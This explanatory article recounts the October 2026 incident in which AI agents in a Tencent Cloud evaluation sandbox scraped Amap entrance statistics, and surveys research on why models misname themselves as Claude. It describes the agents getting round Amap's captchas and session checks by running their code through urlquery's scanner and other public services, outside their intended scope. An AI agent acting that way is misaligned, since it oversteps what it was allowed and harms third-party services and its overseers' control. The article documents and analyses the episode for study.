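# The Amap-scraping agent runs that labelled themselves "claude" (October 2026)

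## The agents that queried Amap and how they were traced to Tencent Cloud

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, AI agents running on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud platform tried to get visitor figures from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. Some of them labelled themselves "claude", the name of an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. When outsiders managed to ask the agents which model they were, some answered that they were Claude. The researchers who discovered the agents think this was probably a mistake. Tencent has since said that it was evaluating third-party models.

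Those researchers are an independent group who call themselves the Swarmchasers. They published a preliminary account, *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), on 4 October, while the agents were still running. They published the full account, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), on 14 October.

Amap, or Gaode in Chinese, is roughly China's equivalent of Google Maps. Eicher and colleagues, citing Alibaba, put its monthly active users at nearly one billion. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, rents out computing capacity as Tencent Cloud, and develops the Hunyuan family of AI models. It often shortens Hunyuan to Hy, which matters for the trace.

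An agent here is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. The Swarmchasers call the whole group a fleet, meaning many agents that do the same kind of task in parallel with no sign of coordination. They reserve "swarm" for agents that explicitly work together, as in several incidents earlier in 2026.

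Perez and colleagues based their choice of word on what they saw on 4 October, the busiest day. They counted four to eight runs active at once, with a peak of 14, and 51 different places in the busiest hour. They found no agent reading another's results and no channel shared between runs. Some programs reappeared in runs about other places, but each time the original was already public, so a later agent could have found and copied it.

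### The question about the gates

The Swarmchasers never saw the wording of the task. DoNews' *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, a column in the Chinese technology press, explains that the question has to be inferred from the agents' programs. It was roughly which entrance most Amap users choose when they navigate to a given place, and what share of them choose it.

FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) lists some of the results the agents got back. For Chengdu Zoo, the north gate had 71% of users, the east gate 23% and the southeast gate 6%. The east gate of Beijing World Park had 41%, and the surface car park of Chengdu's Global Center had 40%. Other runs covered Tongren Hospital, the Wuhan Botanical Garden or the Qinghai Provincial Museum. In at least one run the question was slightly different, and the agent told the researchers that it was checking how many entrance tags Amap shows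 for a scenic spot.

Anyone can see the percentage on Amap's page for the place using an ordinary browser, but Amap tries to keep automated visitors off those pages. When it blocked the agents, they tried other ways to get the data, most of which failed.

Five runs got an entrance share, according to *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost). This agrees with the preliminary report, where Perez and colleagues list two such results on 4 October and add three from 5 and 6 October in an update. One of the five, for the Shanghai Museum, came from a run with no label and no inbox, which the researchers assign to the fleet by inference. The researchers could not tell whether an agent ever read the result or finished its task, according to *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in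 The Straits Times.

The task looks a lot like an exam question. As 钛媒体 points out, the answer is one exact number, which is easy to mark, and only Amap has it, so a model is unlikely to recall it from training. Each run looked up a single place. Some programs accepted a 30-day-old saved copy of the page, which would be an odd choice for someone trying to harvest a competitor's live data. Outsiders could see all this before anyone connected to Tencent had described the project as an evaluation.

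观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents broke out of Tencent's sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code that might cause problems) or entered Amap's internal systems, although its headline, like several others, called the episode a jailbreak. The Swarmchasers use the word "rogue", which is a much weaker claim than escape because they apply it to agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in unintended ways.

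### A frequency count at a hackathon

The discovery was an accident. In early October, a group of researchers, most of whom didn't know one another, joined AI Swarm Dynamics, a hackathon organised by AI Digest and Grove Research. FintecDaily dates the sign-up to 3 October. The team that became the Swarmchasers wanted to build tools for analysing an earlier incident, in which an OpenAI agent had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face.

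One member had already written software to analyse the traffic on urlquery.net, a public security-scanning site. When a user submits a suspicious web address, the site opens it in its own browser and publishes a report with the page's title, a screenshot and the network requests the page triggered. The research organisation Transluce had already named the site in a disclosure about agent activity, so it was a reasonable place to look for more.

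Perez and colleagues counted how often each site was submitted to urlquery and found that Amap ranked first on 4 October. This was strange because Amap had rarely appeared there before. They found one scan of an Amap place page on 25 August and no more until 28 September, when 20 scan reports appeared, all about the Summer Palace in Beijing. On 4 October there were 1,810 reports, covering 213 places.

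The submissions looked more like the work of agents than of an ordinary scraper. *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (岳, 2026), a report for the newspaper National Business Daily, describes the researchers' reasoning. The same place came up repeatedly within a short time, and the method of access kept changing between tries. A scraper written by a person would more likely repeat one method across a long list of places.

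According to 钛媒体, the researchers acknowledge that they put their preliminary report online at the hackathon without first telling Tencent. The fleet stopped at 04:11 UTC on 5 October but resumed at noon, mostly working on places it had not finished. Shortly before the pause, an unknown third party posted a note to one of the agents' inboxes, citing the report and advising the operator to change its infrastructure. The operator does not seem to have taken the advice, because programs from the fleet went on sending results to that inbox until it was full.

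### From the inboxes to Tencent

The agents collected results in inboxes they had created on a public service called webhook.site. Each inbox was a temporary web address that stored whatever anyone sent to it. When the researchers could open an inbox, they could also look up the internet address of the machine that had created it.

Nearly all of these addresses belonged to Tencent Cloud. The preliminary report's timeline entry for 4 October lists 14 of 15 readable Amap inboxes as coming from there. The entry is ambiguous about the fifteenth, which may have come from a different address or only from a different day. By 5 October the researchers could inspect 17 inboxes, and 岳 reports that Tencent Cloud servers had created all of them. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯云声明：AI智能体越狱事件属意外，与混元无关，已加强控制与监控* (2026) places the servers in Hong Kong. After publication, a Python script on Tencent Cloud opened a new inbox when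 the old one hit the service's limit of 50 requests, and four more followed from Tencent Cloud on 6 October.

Cloud companies rent their machines to other people, and FintecDaily cautions that running on Tencent Cloud does not prove that Tencent operated the agents. To link them to Tencent itself, the researchers needed something that a random customer would be unlikely to have.

Much of the fleet's traffic went through urlquery's browser, and those requests exposed only urlquery's address. Sometimes, though, the agents' own code contacted an inbox directly. Each of these requests carried a Via header, which a proxy (a server that forwards other machines' traffic) adds to show that a request passed through it. The header ended in "hysandbox-ats". The "ats" stands for Apache Traffic Server, a widely used proxy program, and "hysandbox" is a custom name chosen by whoever set up the proxy.

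The last link is a wildcard certificate that Tencent obtained on 18 August, about six weeks before the first burst of Amap scans. It covers all addresses that end in hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com. Websites use certificates to prove that they belong to the domain in their address, and an issuer should grant one only to a party that controls the domain. So Tencent itself was using the name "hysandbox" on its own domain, and "hy" is the usual prefix for Hunyuan products.

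The sandbox seems much more likely to have been Tencent's than an outsider's, though none of these clues would be enough alone. Anyone can rent a server in Hong Kong or give a proxy any name. But to produce all of the clues, by chance or as a trick, an outsider would have had to rent Tencent's machines and name the proxy after an obscure Tencent subdomain, for no obvious benefit.

Two weaker observations also fit. When agents put a date in a label late in the UTC day, they wrote the next day's date, which is consistent with a clock set to Chinese time, but also with one set to Singapore time. In a message to the researchers on 7 October, one agent said it was running in a restricted "Tencent hysandbox" with no direct internet connection. But the agents found the researchers' mailbox through the preliminary report, which already mentioned Tencent and the proxy's name, so the agent may partly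 have been repeating what it had read.

Whatever hysandbox is, it was used for more than the questions about gates. On 30 September, two inboxes created from Tencent Cloud received requests through the same proxy in connection with a statistics app unrelated to Amap.

This evidence concerns where the agents' code ran and does not settle which model wrote it. A sandbox executes commands, but the model that writes them may run on another company's servers and send them over the network. A sandbox labelled with Hunyuan's initials could therefore hold agents driven by Hunyuan, Claude, or any other model that Tencent could access or run a copy of. Perez and colleagues went a little further in their first summary, describing the fleet as "likely from Tencent Hy". Ten days later, Eicher and colleagues wrote more narrowly that the sandbox was consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure.

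Later information fits that narrower wording better. A person close to Tencent told the researchers that the agents came from a temporary project of an evaluation team, separate from the team that develops Hunyuan, and that they did not run on Hunyuan models. To identify the model, the Swarmchasers had to use other evidence, mainly a comparison of coding styles, which pointed to Tencent's Hy4 and to GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu.

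### Why the published counts differ

Press accounts give figures for the fleet's activity ranging from about two thousand to more than thirty-five thousand. The figures are counts of different things up to different dates, so they do not really conflict.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,810 | scan reports on urlquery | 4 October only | Perez and colleagues |
| at least 2,048 | Amap queries, on 216 places | to 4 October | FintecDaily |
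| 2,599 | submissions to urlquery involving Amap's domains | to 5 October | 岳 |
| at least 35,300 | network requests to Amap | to 5 October | 岳 |
| more than 2,600 | attempts to extract data | 28 September to 8 October | Eicher and colleagues |
| 2,818 | attempts | 28 September to 8 October | The Straits Times |

The biggest gap is between submissions and requests, because a browser opening one web page fetches many things, such as scripts, images and pieces of the map. The 20 submissions on the evening of 28 September made urlquery's browser send 1,833 requests to Amap, more than 90 for each. Over the whole period to 5 October, the average was nearer 14. Headlines citing 35,000 requests or 2,600 attempts therefore describe much the same activity.

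The smaller differences are harder to explain. The preliminary report's daily counts of scan reports, plus three submissions on 29 September, add up to exactly 2,048, so FintecDaily's figure is probably that sum. The count of submissions covers every host under Amap's two domains and is higher even for the same day. For 1 October, Perez and colleagues list 67 reports in their timeline but at least 90 submissions in their traffic table. This wider coverage would explain part of the gap between 2,048 and 2,599, and the early hours of 5 October, before the pause, may explain some of the rest.

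The figure of 2,818 is compatible with "more than 2,600", though that would be an unusual way to round it. Reuters attributes the number to the Swarmchasers without saying what it includes. FintecDaily adds that some records expire before anyone can save them, so its total is a lower bound, and the other totals presumably are too. The fleet made somewhat under three thousand recorded attempts, about two thirds of them on a single day.

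### Dates

Times are in UTC. The entries up to 6 October follow the preliminary report and its update.

- **28 September:** The first 20 scan reports appear at 20:57, all on the Summer Palace.
- **30 September:** The fleet produces 144 reports on nine places. The first "claude" label appears late that evening.
- **1 October:** There are 67 reports on seven places, followed by a day with none.
- **4 October:** Activity peaks at 1,810 reports. The Swarmchasers publish their preliminary report.
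- **5 October:** The fleet pauses at 04:11 and resumes at 12:00.
- **6 October:** New inboxes appear, again from Tencent Cloud addresses.
- **7 October:** The researchers exchange messages with agents through a mailbox that they had advertised in text invisible to human readers.
- **8 October:** The recorded activity ends.
- **14 October:** The Swarmchasers publish the full report, which includes the account from the person close to Tencent.
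- **16 October:** Tencent confirms publicly that the agents came from an evaluation of third-party models and did not run on Hunyuan. Alibaba declines to comment to Reuters.

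## Why some models call themselves Claude when they are not

The first "claude" label appeared in the Amap traffic on 30 September 2026. By then, users had been reporting for months that other companies' models introduced themselves as Claude, and several groups of researchers had measured how often models get their own name wrong. The label could therefore have come from another company's model misidentifying itself.

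A language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate which word is likely to come next in a text. The weights contain no entry where the model could look up its own name, so its answer to "Who are you?" has to come either from training, which set the weights, or from the text it is given. That text often begins with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, and many system prompts include a name.

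Models are worse at identifying themselves without a system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compared models in their public web apps with models reached through an API, the connection that software developers use. The web apps appear to have system prompts that state the model's identity. Through the API, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave badly confused answers about its identity, especially when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar problems.

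The formatting of a conversation can change how a model describes itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight small open models with and without the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" with the template, and more phrases like "I feel" without it. The experiment was not about product names, but Maczan's advice not to take a model's description of itself literally applies to them too.

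### How a model learns the wrong name

*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) divides the training of a large model into three stages. In the first, called pre-training, the company trains a giant auto-complete on text from the internet. It then adds more specialised, higher-quality text. Finally, it turns the result into an assistant with a personality and the ability to use tools. The model can learn a wrong name from the web text or from the examples in the last stage, which is also when the company would normally teach it the right one.

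Web text now includes many conversations with chatbots, and even more writing about them. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a set of experiments from July 2026, counted 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek in the pre-training text of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It also found a conversation in an older collection of web text in which a user asks about Anthropic's Claude and the reply is marked as coming from Claude.

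Suppose a new company wants to call its model Robin, and the model's training text has 1,000 passages in which an AI assistant introduces itself with the words "I am". Suppose also that the next word is "ChatGPT" in 800 of them, "Claude" in 150 and some other name in 50. It is never "Robin", because Robin did not exist when people wrote the passages. A next-word predictor that has learned these frequencies will complete "I am" with "ChatGPT" 80% of the time and with "Claude" 15% of the time.

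Now suppose that the conversation so far reads like one of Claude's, and that this style occurs in 120 of the 150 Claude passages, 80 of the 800 ChatGPT passages and none of the others. Of the 200 passages that match, 120 continue with "Claude", so the probability of "Claude" is now 60%, although ChatGPT is still far more common in the text as a whole. The model can therefore name another company's product while predicting its training text correctly.

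The company can correct this by adding training examples in which the assistant says "I am Robin". With enough examples in enough different settings, the model should call itself Robin everywhere. But if nearly all the examples are short chats in English, the model may still favor the names that were common in its earlier training data when it is writing in Chinese or is in the middle of a long coding task.

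Real models behave much like this, and tend to use a familiar assistant's name when they have not learned their own. Before any training as an assistant, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of answers and as Claude in 4.0%. After it was trained on 1,000 answers to everyday questions, all written by people, its rate of claiming to be GPT rose to 45.5%. Part of the rise came from the model naming *some* AI more often, but GPT's share of the names also went up. A commenter on another survey, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, recalled that models with training text from before 2022 would identify themselves as Siri or Alexa.

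A model can pick up a name more directly through distillation, which means training it on another model's outputs. Claude's answers sometimes include the word "Claude", and a model trained on them may learn to say it too. A commenter on *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 study of seven models, objected that a company could simply replace "Claude" with its own product's name before training.

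That might not be enough. The OLMo experiment also used Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the everyday questions, after removing every question and answer that mentioned a model or an AI company. After training on 1,000 of the remaining answers, OLMo called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, against 2.8% after training on the human answers. Answers from the newer Claude Sonnet 5 had about the same effect. As in the Robin example, the likely cause is that the model had already learned from web text how Claude writes, and that whoever writes like this is called Claude.

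To check whether style or content caused the effect, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in caveman English ("Brazil have Rio de Janeiro"), which kept the content but removed the style. They tried this on the three assistant models that had reacted most to the original answers, and the effect almost vanished in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rise shrank from 66 percentage points to 28, so content seems to matter somewhat too. Each experiment was a single training run, tested with 22 identity questions asked eight times each, which is enough to detect a jump from 3% to 53% but not small differences.

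Some companies' identity training holds up much better than others'. The same researchers trained ten finished assistant models on Claude's answers. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, but Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model went from saying it was Claude in 0.6% of answers to saying so in 40.3%. Identity training can also fail to cover the name "Claude". So many open models used to say they were ChatGPT that companies probably now train specifically against that name.

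### GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

In June and July 2026, users reported that two new Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were calling themselves Claude. GLM is one of the two model families that the Swarmchasers' comparison of coding styles later pointed to.

Most of these reports were screenshots or descriptions of single chats. It is hard to tell from a screenshot what the system prompt was, or how many times the user tried before getting the answer. This matters because a single line is usually enough to change the name a model gives itself. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested 38 combinations of model and name, telling each model that it was some other model. In 29 of them, the model went along with it at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten runs.

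In the same study, the researchers also asked the models to identify themselves when the system prompt was empty, which is a fairer test. On 17 July, Kimi K3 said it was Kimi six times and Claude four times. GLM 5.2 said it was GLM all ten times. None of the other five models claimed a different identity. When the researchers retested Kimi K3 on 20 July, it gave the right name all ten times, and they found no claims to be Claude in 40 further answers. They suspect Moonshot had fixed something on its servers.

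Ten answers are too few to estimate these rates precisely. By the study's own method for calculating uncertainty, four out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 69%, and GLM 5.2's zero out of ten with any rate up to about 28%. The test therefore makes it unlikely that GLM 5.2 says it is Claude most of the time when asked directly with nothing else in the prompt, but it does not show that the users were wrong about GLM.

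The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* summarises a test of Kimi K3 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the model mostly claimed to be Claude in response to one phrasing. His comparison models, a Qwen and a GPT, never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each.

Greenblatt also wrote the beginning of Kimi K3's answer and let the model continue. Kimi K3 produced dated model codes such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". The real Claude models never give these codes as their own, so Kimi K3 is unlikely to have learned them from ordinary Claude chats. Records of API use contain such codes, but so do public documentation and other people's programs. The codes are better evidence of training on Claude's data than the name "Claude" alone, but they are not conclusive.

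Telling GLM 5.2 that it was Claude also changed how it answered other questions. With no identity in the prompt, it gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics that are sensitive in China. With the single line "You are Claude", it did so for 85%. It also began to write more like Claude, using a favourite phrase of Claude's about being honest "with you" in 42% of answers instead of 12%. But it overdid the imitation, writing "I appreciate" in 61% of answers and using dashes in 93%, while the real Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "I appreciate" in 1% and used no dashes. This looks like a stereotype of Claude, which a model could pick up from web text as well as from Claude itself.

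Kimi K3's style hardly changed with the same instruction. It called itself Claude in only five of ten runs, although it had already done so in four of ten with an empty system prompt. The Qwen model that learned to say "Claude" in the July experiments didn't start expressing Claude's views either, and still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. The name a model uses seems only loosely connected to the rest of its behaviour. A GLM model running the Amap agents could therefore have called itself Claude without any general tendency to do so, if the software around it supplied the name.

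### How often models name the wrong maker

The most recent test suggests that the best American models are fairly good at identifying themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, published on 5 December, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which AI model they were. The models could make several guesses and give each a weight. They named the right family, Claude or ChatGPT, but did not correctly identify their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version.

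Variengien describes these as quick experimental results. In a further test, the models could search the web and write code to measure their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. The changes they did make came mostly from working out how recent their training text was and assuming they were a model released after that. Variengien suggests that models base their view of themselves largely on what people have written about earlier models.

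The largest count across a wider range of companies is the *Data Explorer* from ZenMux, which sells access to many models. It covers 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. The models identified themselves correctly in 84.5% of answers and named another company in 8.2%. In most of the rest, they refused or gave no clear identity.

ZenMux also calculates a balance for each maker by taking the number of times other companies' models identified themselves as that maker's and subtracting the number of times its own models identified themselves as another company's. OpenAI has the highest balance, at +1,537, followed by Anthropic at +1,141. Tencent has the third lowest, at −727, after DeepSeek and LongCat, the model of the delivery company Meituan. Zhipu, listed under its international name Z.ai, has −246.

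A negative balance gives a minimum number of errors, so Tencent's models named another company at least 727 times. That is a lot, given that the average model in the test gave about 1,056 answers. But these are raw counts, and a company with more models in the test had more chances to make errors. The balance also doesn't show which companies Tencent's models named, though Anthropic was one of the companies that models in general wrongly named most often.

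Other studies have found the same names to be popular. *STEMMA*, published in August 2026, used adversarial questioning to make models misstate their identity. In most of the false claims, the model said it came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, from early 2026, queried 102 models with no system prompt. Probably 38 of them named another model at least once. The text also gives this number as 36, but 64 models were consistent. Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, was wrong in 39% of answers and could reply to a plain "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. A DeepSeek model had the highest error rate, at 77%. The survey left out 25 other models because every available provider added hidden instructions, which could have included a name.

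*Just Ask* (January 2026) found that 11 of 41 models misidentified their developer. Four of the 11, made by the Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, Mistral and Prime Intellect, named Anthropic.

| Source | Models | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZenMux | 48 | answers that named another company | 8.2% of 50,700 answers |
| *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* | 7 | models that claimed another identity with an empty system prompt | 1 model, in 4 of 10 answers |
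| *Some models don’t identify with their official name* | 102 | models that named another model at least once in 56 queries | 38 models (37%) |
| *Just Ask* | 41 | models that claimed another developer | 11 models (26.8%) |

The rates differ mainly because the studies count different things. A model that is wrong once in 56 queries counts fully in the survey of 102 models, but would add very little to a share of answers. The questions also differ. Asking "Are you Claude?" invites a yes, and some models tend to agree with the user. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a sweep from the summer of 2026, guards against this by also asking models whether they are "Solace", "Cobalt" or "Meridian-4", which are control names. If a model also says yes to those, its yes to "Claude" is very weak evidence that it identifies as Claude.

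### The dispute over distillation

A model that calls itself Claude is an embarrassment for its maker partly because Anthropic has accused three Chinese competitors of large-scale campaigns to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

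Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, which companies use to make smaller versions of their own models, but complains that these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted coding and tool use, the skills an agent needs. DeepSeek's operation included having Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers.

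The statement does not mention Zhipu or Tencent. It also came out months before GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so it can't show what either model was trained on. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners, not from what any model called itself. It matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check these records, but they are much more direct evidence than a chatbot's answer about which model it is.

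The public evidence that GLM 5.2 was distilled from Claude is weaker. *GLM 5.2 is the new best open model*, a commentary from June, says it would be very surprising if Zhipu had not distilled it heavily from Claude Opus, but offers this only as an informed guess.

Many of the replies to these accusations concern how much distillation matters, and the arguments below are all compatible with it having happened. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that the White House issued a memorandum on the subject in April and that Anthropic raised it again in a policy paper in May. He argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3's abilities, but nowhere near all of it. He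 quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who doubts that distillation can explain away the model's performance. Others reply that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, and are in no position to object.

A false name is poor evidence that a model was distilled from another, because Claude gives false names too. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said on one prompt that it was ChatGPT and on another that it came from DeepSeek. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, an article from June 2026, describes a user who got the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to call itself Qwen in Chinese. The user had suspected a fake service, but got the same answer through Anthropic's official API. Another user got the right answer by asking in English. The article concludes that the likely cause was a fault in how Claude handles its identity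 in Chinese, perhaps from stray training text, and not distillation. If Kimi's "I am Claude" were proof of distillation, Claude's answers would also prove that Anthropic copied three of its competitors.

A model distilled from another can also give its own name correctly. Kimi K3 stopped claiming to be Claude within three days in July, and Moonshot is very unlikely to have retrained such a large model from scratch in that time. Any Claude text it had learned from was presumably still part of its training history on 20 July, when it gave its name correctly every time. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* also treats direct identity questions as weak evidence of distillation, because pre-training text affects the answer, a little training on style can produce a false name, and later training can suppress one.

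### How much a claimed name is worth

A model's answer about its own identity is still some evidence of which model it is. Most models in ZenMux's count identified themselves correctly, and Variengien found that current Claude models correctly identify themselves as Claude. The strength of "I am Claude" as evidence depends on how often the other candidate models would give the same answer.

Suppose Claude gives its name almost every time, and another candidate says "Claude" in four answers out of ten, as Kimi K3 did on 17 July. One such answer then raises the odds that the model is Claude rather than the other candidate by a factor of only about two and a half. If the other candidate says "Claude" in one answer out of a hundred, the odds rise about a hundredfold. For most models, nobody has measured this rate under the conditions in which agents work, in the middle of a long task with a system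 prompt and tools.

A model that calls itself "Claude" in some English runs and gives a different name in others, under the same instructions, is probably not a current Claude model. This inference is much weaker in Chinese, because Claude has given several wrong names for itself in that language.

A precise version number is a reason to be more suspicious of an agent's claim to be Claude. The Claude models Variengien studied couldn't state their version correctly unless someone told them. In the July experiments, the models that picked up an identity from Claude's or GPT's answers mostly named older, better-known versions than the ones that had written the answers. An agent that gives an exact and current version has probably read it somewhere, most likely in its instructions.

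There are better ways to identify a model than asking it what it is. *Forty Questions* (October 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to questions unrelated to identity, such as "Name a color". Models often give the same popular answers, but a model that departs from them tends to do so in the same way each time. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

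The researchers also used the method to check 96 services against the models they claimed to offer, and 92 matched. One of the other four was running a substitute. A service sold under another model's name can therefore call itself Claude because it really is Claude. *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?* (Świstak, 2026) mentions reports from September that some Chinese providers were secretly passing requests on to Anthropic's models. This test needs a model that will answer dozens of questions on demand, but the Swarmchasers had only the programs the agents left in public and a few messages.

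## The "claude" labels of 30 September to 4 October

The word "claude" first appeared in the Amap agents' traffic at 23:36 UTC on 30 September (07:36 on 1 October in China, a public holiday there), before anyone had asked the agents which model they were. In their preliminary report, Perez and colleagues counted 211 scan reports with a "claude" label, 202 of them from 4 October.

### What the labels were

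The agents left so much text in public because of how they used urlquery. Amap's pages require a real browser to generate a session cookie and a security token, and visitors who look suspicious also have to solve a captcha. The agents couldn't pass these checks from their sandbox, so they used urlquery's browser. According to 钛媒体, an agent wrote a small program, encoded it in a web address and submitted the address for scanning. When urlquery's browser opened the address, it ran the program, which wrote its result into the page's title or sent it to one of the agents' inboxes. Eicher and colleagues add that some results came back in the addresses of the program's requests.

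A scan report can include tags, the short pieces of text that agents added to mark their work. Eicher and colleagues treat "claude" as a name in a tag. In an invented example, an agent working on Chengdu Zoo might have tagged a submission "claude-zoo-1004". A program would run just as well without such a tag, but the tag presumably helped the agent find its own result in a long public list or tell one attempt from another.

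The researchers noticed from dates in some tags that the agents' calendar ran ahead of UTC. They also used the tags to follow the fleet, and dated the pause on 5 October from the last tagged scan, at 04:11 UTC. But the agents did not tag everything, as the run on the Shanghai Museum showed.

The proxy added the "hysandbox-ats" header automatically, but the agent wrote the tags itself. A tag can therefore contain anything the model believes, has read or was given in its instructions. The agent may have typed "claude" without choosing it, for example if its system prompt supplied the name or a fixed format for tags.

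In one respect the labels are better evidence than the answers that agents gave the researchers on 7 October, because they came before the publicity. The evidence in the preliminary report runs to 00:45 UTC on 5 October, and the first known reaction to the report in the fleet's inboxes was the outsider's note at 03:33. It's therefore unlikely that the agents in this count had read reports that they were calling themselves Claude, or that a prankster had added labels to match the story.

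### How many there were

The daily figures from Perez and colleagues show how unevenly the fleet worked.

| Date (UTC) | Scan reports | Places | Reports per place | "claude" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | 20 | 1 | 20 | none |
| 29 September | 3 | not given | not given | none |
| 30 September | 144 | 9 | 16 | at least 1 |
| 1 October | 67 | 7 | about 10 | at most 8 |
| 2 October | 0 | 0 | – | none |
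| 3 October | 4 | 2 | 2 | at most 4 |
| 4 October | 1,810 | 213 | 8.5 | 202 |

(The figure for 29 September is for submissions. The limits for 1 and 3 October follow from the total of 211.)

About 11% of the reports from 4 October had the label, compared with about 10% (211 of roughly 2,048) for the whole period. Only nine labelled reports are from outside 4 October, and some of those could be from the first 45 minutes of 5 October, which the evidence also covers.

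The larger totals in the press cover a longer period than the labels, so dividing 211 by one of them gives too low a percentage. Using the 2,599 submissions that 岳 reports, for example, would give about 8%.

No labels appear before 23:36 on 30 September, perhaps because something changed that evening, such as the model or its instructions, or perhaps by chance. The fleet had worked on only about ten places by then. If one run in nine used the label, nine runs in a row would have no label about a third of the time.

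The labels may also have started when they did for a practical reason. If they were mostly inside agents' own programs, they could hardly have appeared much sooner. Until the evening of 30 September, nearly all the submissions were what Perez and colleagues call "direct", apparently plain Amap addresses. The first six "carrier" submissions, apparently pages that carried an agent's own program, came between 18:00 and midnight that day, the same six hours as the first label.

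### Why a tenth of the reports is not a tenth of the agents

According to the headline of *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (Downing, 2026), a Tom's Hardware story of 7 October, some runs labelled themselves "claude". This is accurate and close to the researchers' own wording. But the 211 are scan reports, and one run could leave many.

The figures for 4 October show how much this matters. Suppose that each of the 213 places had one run, so that runs averaged 8.5 reports each. If the runs that used the label were typical and put it on every report, there were about 24 of them, or 11% of runs. If they were as persistent as the agents that left 20 reports on the Summer Palace on the first evening, there were only about ten, or 5%. But if each used the label just once, there were 202 of them, which is nearly every run.

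The last case is unlikely, because an agent that has started using a tag will probably keep it for a while. Still, anywhere from a handful of runs to almost all of them could have produced this number of reports. The number of runs is also uncertain, because on 5 October the fleet went back to places it had not finished, so some places probably had more than one run.

Counting reports also gives more weight to the runs that struggled. An agent that found its answer in a saved copy of the page had no reason to keep submitting programs, while one that kept hitting the captcha might submit twenty. If the agents that wrote "claude" were worse at the task, or more likely to keep trying, their share of the reports would be higher than their share of the runs.

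About nine in ten reports lack the label, which is not evidence against Claude, because an agent looking up a zoo entrance has no particular reason to write down which model it is. Eicher and colleagues found that the real Claude starts using its name in tags after mentioning it earlier in the same conversation, so a fleet made up entirely of Claude agents could leave many reports unlabelled if nothing earlier in the run had brought up the name. The 11% is also not comparable with the rates at which models give a wrong name when asked, such as the 8.2% in ZenMux's test, because these agents volunteered a name while doing something else.

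Much of the fleet's work also happened outside urlquery, so a count of urlquery reports would miss any labels used elsewhere. Someone or something began saving Amap pages for the fleet's first places to the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, at 18:37 UTC on 28 September, more than two hours before the first scan report. FintecDaily lists other routes, including Baidu's translation service and Jina, a tool that fetches web pages and returns their text. The agents' private reasoning, and the code they ran only inside the sandbox, never became public.

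FintecDaily says the agents labelled themselves Claude in large numbers and calls this actively lying about their identity. Two hundred labels is a lot, but they might have come from only a few dozen agents. Calling it lying requires evidence of intent, which a count can't provide. If the label was meant as a disguise, it was used carelessly, because most of the reports didn't include it.

### Copied code

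An agent could also have written "claude" without meaning anything by it, because the word was already in a program it was reusing.

The simplest case is an agent reusing its own work. When a program fails, fixing the broken part and resubmitting it is quicker than starting over, and a harmless tag can stay in. The model may therefore have written the word only once for eight labelled reports from one run. This copying inflates the number of labels but doesn't affect what the first one means, because the same agent wrote it.

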